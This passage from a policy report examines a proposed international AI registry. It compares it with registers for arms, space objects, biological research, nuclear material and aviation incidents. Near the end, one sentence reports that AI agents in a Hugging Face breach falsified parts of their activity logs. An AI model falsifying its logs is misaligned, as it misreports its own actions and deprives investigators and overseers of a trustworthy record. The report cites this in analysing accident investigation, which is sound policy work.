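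Filing an inventory benefits a country less than exchanging warnings does. A rival could learn from the inventory which developers are ahead, how much computing power they have and which of them depend on imported chips. If the rival stopped sending warnings, the government could stop too, but it couldn't take back the information in an inventory it had already filed.

Exchanging accurate lists might still make both powers safer, because a government that doesn't know how far its rival has got may assume the worst and race harder. But neither could rely on the other's list without inspections, which would reveal even more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with technical information that isn't sensitive. A list of released models would qualify, since Epoch AI already compiles one from public sources. The two powers have much stronger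 reasons to refuse to share a list of planned training runs.

### Military models

The General Assembly limited the UN's Panel and Dialogue to non-military AI. The EU's AI Act likewise does not apply to AI systems that organisations, including private companies, sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. States discuss military AI in separate UN meetings. At one in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026). These meetings are informal, so they can't oblige a state to declare anything.

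The EU's exclusion applies only to exclusively military uses, so it leaves out less than it might seem to. If Larch's developer sold the model to both hospitals and a defence ministry, the EU's rules would still cover the civilian product. They would not cover a version that the developer retrained for the ministry with the safeguards removed, provided its only use was military, so Larch's registry entry would be accurate but omit the most dangerous version.

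Outsiders can't tell how much of the frontier is hidden in this way. Companies with civilian customers built most of the publicly known frontier models, so a register would probably include the models on which many military versions are based. The gap would grow if governments began training frontier models in their own data centres. Governments want the technology for defence, and at the UN in September Prime Minister Burnham announced an American-British partnership on it.

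A complete chip registry could at least give an upper bound on the hidden part. Suppose a country has 4 million advanced chips, and civilian records account for 3.8 million. Training Larch took 35,000 chips for four months, so the other 200,000 could train five models of that size at once, or 15 in a year. The same subtraction would give a foreign intelligence service a useful estimate of military capacity, so a secretive government might refuse to publish even totals.

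### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries have no frontier developers to protect and would mainly consult the registry. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could find out which model was inside a logistics firm's software, whether it had failed elsewhere and whether anyone had tested it in Kiswahili. Costa Rica's representative said in Geneva that countries can't responsibly adopt one another's health systems or judicial tools if their definitions of risk, documents and audit results are incompatible.

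She also worried about who would control the evidence. She thought the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure and which benchmarks and languages they use. Gill said this may force states with little capacity of their own to choose between adopting a dominant framework that doesn't suit local conditions and risking exclusion from data flows, trade and investment. An international register could make this worse if a few rich states designed its form and made filing a condition of trade.

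These countries want different things. At the General Assembly, Bangladesh's prime minister warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Nigeria's vice-president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", while Argentina's president objected that state control over AI gives governments "the power to limit what others may create", Hendrix reports. Nigeria and Argentina would find it easier to accept a register that only collected facts than one linked to licences. Help with training and equipment might attract Bangladesh. China has noticed this demand. In *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) addressed a group of UN members that works on AI skills.

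Even a free and open record would be of little use to a ministry with nobody to read it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, let alone staff who can interpret a cybersecurity test. If each of the 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives hired the 15 people needed to read every event in the OECD's monitor, 1,770 people would be reading the same reports. One shared office could read them once and send each country the few that concerned products in use there. The office would need staff from those countries, which would otherwise again depend on others' judgement.

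Small countries can also contribute. Estonia is developing identity and registry frameworks for AI agents, with a pilot in the public sector, so that the state can tell which agents it is dealing with and who is accountable for them.

### Who could host the record

No existing organisation has the right members, enough trust and the ability to move quickly.

| Host | Members | Trust | Speed so far |
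|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Potentially every state; about 170 took part in the Geneva Dialogue | China and many developing countries prefer it; the United States rejects a governing role | 33 months from the creation of the advisory body to the Panel's first report |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy states, including the United States but not China | Good among members; others may see a rich countries' club | A definition of incidents in 2024, a common form in 2025 |
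| Network of safety institutes | Ten, including the United States and the EU but not China | Its testers already share their methods | A joint test in the month of its launch |
| Small club of states | As few as two | Depends on the members; China has objected to clubs that exclude it | Five days from the American proposal for an incident channel to the announcement |

The five days are less impressive given that the channel still had no public rules in mid-November. Small groups can agree quickly partly because they postpone the difficult details, and a registry consists of such details. The UN is also slow partly because it includes every country.

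The work could be divided, with the OECD maintaining the incident form and the institutes running the tests. A small UN office could keep the index of identifiers and public warnings, open to every state, while national authorities held the files. China could file through the UN without joining the OECD or the network. The United States could contribute through the OECD and the network, to which it already belongs, and could truthfully say that it had given the UN no control over its companies. Somebody would have to reconcile the parts, and Washington might object even to a UN index, but this arrangement would require less of each government than a new agency with powers over all of them.

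A group of countries that wanted to start sooner could use the same form and invite others to join later. It should let new members vote on changes to the form from the day they join, because China and many developing countries object most to rules written without them.

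## What earlier international registers achieved

States already file declarations with international bodies about weapons, satellites, biological laboratories, nuclear material and air accidents. The record of these filings is the best available evidence on whether governments keep filing once they have agreed to. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) names two of these bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), as precedents for an organisation that would set AI safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

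### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN arms register most resembles the voluntary AI schemes that governments proposed in 2026. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, after the Gulf War, which Iraq had fought with foreign-supplied weapons. Every year the Assembly asks but does not require UN members to declare their exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. States can also declare small arms, as well as the weapons they already hold or make at home.

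The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says 82 states reported to the register for 1992. *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014), from the news agency IPS, puts the peak at 126 states in 2001. Government experts who reviewed the register for the United Nations (2016) counted 113 reports in 2007 but only 52 in 2012. Late filing makes the counts uncertain, and sources disagree about the low point. Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, give an all-time low of 41 in 2021, while *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops about reporting* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, gives 46 in 2017. UNODA (2026) received 71 reports in 2024 and 75 in 2025, when 39% of UN members reported.

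Most of the states that stopped filing had little to declare. "Nil" returns, in which a state declares that it traded no major weapons, fell from about 60 of 113 reports in 2007 to 13 of 52 in 2012. That drop accounts for about 47 of the 61 reports that disappeared. The largest exporters mostly kept filing, and UNODA estimates that the register still captures around 90% of the volume of the arms trade.

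An AI register could also cover most frontier models with reports from a few countries. But unless countries with no frontier developers file nil returns, nobody could distinguish them from countries that have not answered. UNODA now accepts nil returns that are valid for three years, and an AI register could do the same.

Votes for the arms register have poorly predicted which states would file reports. United Nations experts found that 69 of the 163 states that voted for it in 2011 or 2013 filed nothing between 2011 and 2015. Even among the 96 states that sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 filed nothing. When UNODA sent members a questionnaire about why states don't report, 17 replied. The signatures on the autumn's two AI texts are therefore weak evidence that the signatories would file with an AI registry.

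Nobody at the UN verifies the entries in its arms register, but exporters and importers both report, so outsiders can compare their figures. Wezeman and Wezeman found that for 2019, exporters declared sending 445 armoured vehicles to states that also filed reports, while importers declared receiving only 100 from exporters that filed. Italy declared 11,448 armoured vehicles exported to the United States in 2021, a number unrelated to any real delivery, and the American report for 2020 left out an estimated 50 F-35 fighters. Only the developer would file an AI registration, so outsiders could not make even this rough comparison. They could compare reports of incidents if developers and users both filed them.

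States have become more open about arms exports since 1991. All 20 of the largest exporters have published export data through the register or a later treaty, while only a handful published any 30 years earlier, according to UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022). The register probably helped, though national parliaments and journalists also pressed for openness. Its effect on trust between states is harder to detect, and Wezeman and Wezeman call it limited.

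Countries reveal much more about the weapons they buy than about those they build. Only four states declared domestic production for 2021. An AI register that listed only released models would have a similar gap.

### The same weapons under a binding treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires yearly reports on much the same weapons as the voluntary register, which gives a rare chance to see whether a legal duty increases reporting. According to *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), 72 of the 113 states that owed a report for 2024 had filed it by October 2025. That is 64%, compared with 39% for the voluntary register. Part of the difference must come from who joins, since states that ratify such a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway.

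Compliance has fallen only slightly. At a similar stage in 2016, 70% of the reports due for 2015 had arrived. The decline looks steeper when compared with the 87% that have arrived by now, but that figure includes ten years of late filings.

The treaty also lets states hide their reports from the public, and 22 of the 72 did. Another 23 states have never filed a report. Of the 41 that had not reported for 2024, 26 were among the world's poorest countries or small islands, which suggests that many lack the staff. France was also among the 41, and a lack of staff would not explain its missing report.

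Since 2022, states have been able to tick a box on the treaty form to have the same report sent to the UN's voluntary register. Reports to the register rose from 41 to 56 that year, and Wezeman and Wezeman consider the box a significant reason. An AI developer that already reports to the European Commission could likewise authorise the Commission to forward the basic facts to an international registry.

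### Objects launched into space

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires its parties to keep a national list of the objects they launch into space and to send the entries to the UN. More than 70 states have joined. According to the reference article *Registration Convention*, each entry gives the launching state, a registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function.

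By July 2025 states had registered about 88% of all satellites and other spacecraft ever launched, according to the *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, kept by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). A 2023 UNOOSA publication had put the share at about 92%, or 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites. Companies have since launched thousands more, and the share would fall if states registered them months after launch.

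Satellites missing from the UN register are easy to notice, even without UN inspectors, because governments and amateurs track satellites with radar and telescopes. The total is therefore known independently of what states declare. Checking what a satellite does is much harder. Russia registers its military satellites with a stock phrase about tasks for its defence ministry, so a reader learns very little about what they do.

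Registration also benefits the state that files, because under the Outer Space Treaty that state keeps legal control over the object. Other states can use the register to find out who is responsible if the object causes damage. Private companies own most new satellites, but their governments license and register them.

Released AI models resemble satellites in that private firms build them and outsiders can see them. Epoch AI's list could help outsiders track these models, as telescopes help them track satellites. Outsiders generally cannot see a model that a company uses only in-house.

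### Declarations on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, as a political commitment rather than a treaty obligation. States declare high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

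Seventeen states filed declarations in 1987. The number reached 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). That is about 60% of the parties. Each state decides whether to make its declaration public, and many share theirs only with other parties.

Biological declarations have become more common and arms reports rarer, although no treaty requires either and nobody verifies them. A likely reason is that since 2007 a small support unit in Geneva has reminded states to file biological declarations and helped them do it, and a state with nothing new to declare can tick a box.

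A register can receive more declarations without those declarations becoming more truthful. The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's annual declarations from 1987 but did not declare its huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. States then spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect defence research and company secrets. AI developers and governments would raise the same objections to inspections of their models.

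### How nuclear inspectors check declarations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. More than 180 states have the necessary agreements in force. Each declares its uranium and plutonium and reports every change.

Inspectors treat a nuclear plant somewhat like a bank, using this formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

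Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the amount at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the amount measured at the end. A plant that starts with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90 should have 410. If staff measure only 409, one kilogram is unaccounted for.

The inspectors then ask whether measurement error could explain the loss. They compare the plant's books with reports from the states that sent or received the material, weigh and sample some of it themselves, and use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. Their benchmark is eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. At a large plant, inspectors can't reliably detect the loss of that amount from accounts alone. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as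 much as 80 kilograms, ten times the benchmark.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, declared its nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors visit. Its accounts appeared to be in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had visited regularly, in buildings they had no right to enter on routine visits.

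The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had few means of finding out whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close this gap. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of undeclared work.

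About 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Joining remains voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. But safeguards are the only one of the five arrangements in which international inspectors routinely check what states declare. Governments accepted the tougher version only after a serious failure, and it still took six years to write.

### Aviation's accident and incident reports

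Singapore's Prime Minister took aviation as his model for sharing information about AI failures. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which has 193 parties, requires a state to investigate certain accidents on its territory. ICAO's rules require the investigation to aim only at preventing another accident and keep it separate from any attempt to assign blame. Police and courts can still pursue those responsible through their own proceedings.

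The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who has access to the evidence. The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible, though many final reports take longer. States send data on accidents and serious incidents to ICAO in a common format, and ICAO audits how well they run their safety systems.

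This would settle much of the dispute over Larch's November incident. Kenya, where the harm happened, would lead the investigation. The United States would take part as the developer's country and help the investigators obtain the developer's logs.

Near misses need a different approach, because when there is no wreck, often only the crew know that anything went wrong. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

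The American aviation regulator started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the regulator waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year. It is hard to say how many lives it has saved, because nobody can tell how many near misses go unreported, and better engines, radar and training have also made flying safer.

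Prompt reporting doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in November 2018, describing a faulty sensor and repeated commands that pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Governments around the world then grounded the model within days, which they could do because every airliner has a known type, owner and country of registration.

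### What seems to make a register work

The table compares the five registers. For the nuclear and aviation systems, participation means membership in the agreement, which is easier than filing a good report every year.

| Record | Duty | Latest participation and peak | Who checks | What the filer gains | Ease of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms | Voluntary | 75 states in 2025; 126 in 2001 | Nobody, though outsiders compare reports | Little | Fairly easy, but definitions vary |
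| Space objects | Treaty | 88% of objects in 2025; about 92% in 2023 | Outsiders who track orbits | Legal control of the object | Easy |
| Biological research | Political commitment | 113 states in 2024, the record | Nobody | Little | Hard, since the same research can serve medicine or weapons |
| Nuclear material | Treaty | More than 180 states, near the peak; about 140 with the protocol | IAEA inspectors | Access to civilian nuclear trade | Easy if declared, hard if hidden |
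| Aviation | Treaty for accidents; national rules for near misses | 193 states, the peak | Investigators; ICAO audits states | Protection for pilots who report | Accidents easy, near misses hard |

Five cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence. A binding duty to report probably raises the number of reports, as the two arms schemes suggest, but it does not make states file on time.

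Verification matters more for accuracy than for participation. The number of biological declarations reached a record without it, but the Soviet Union's declarations were false. The number of participating governments would therefore be a poor measure of an AI registry's success. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be highly difficult, though they think those powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

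When others can't see an event, it seems essential that the person who reports it benefits. Pilots gained protection by reporting, and they did report, which is some evidence for a safe harbour for AI incidents.

Objects that outsiders can see are also easier to register completely. A list of released frontier models could plausibly match the space register's 88% coverage, since most come from a few large firms that want publicity. The biological declarations are a better guide to how a list of secret models might turn out.

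### Where AI breaks the comparison

Plutonium that leaves one plant has to arrive somewhere else, so a shortfall in the accounts can indicate that some is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, so an inventory would not show a loss. Copies also can't be weighed, and they don't leave the kind of physical trace that inspectors find by wiping a surface.

Chips are more like nuclear material because they are physical and hard to make, and an inspector could account for the time they run. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips that trained Larch would provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If the inspector could account for their use to within 2%, the uncertainty would be about 17.5 million chip-hours. Training Larch took 100 million, so the inspector would notice a second run of that size. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would need only about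 3.5 million chip-hours, which is within the uncertainty, so it could go undetected.

Nuclear inspectors can keep the same benchmark for decades because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs changes little, but AI has no such constant. Scholefield and colleagues found that international proposals set compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and that some researchers would revise the threshold every couple of months.

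The nuclear treaty also exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory safeguards. An AI treaty that did the same for the leading AI powers would exempt the United States and China.

Aviation's methods transfer better, but they too rely on conditions that AI lacks. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, while an AI developer's staff may be thousands of kilometres from the harm. Crash investigators can use flight recorders, which don't falsify data, but the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified parts of their activity logs. Regulators approve an aircraft's design and any major change to it, so investigators know which version crashed. AI developers, by contrast, adjust their models almost weekly, usually without seeking approval.

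Yearly filing is too slow for frontier AI. States have until 31 May to report the previous calendar year's transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, so a tank delivered in January may not be reported until 17 months later. AI models mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in less time than that.
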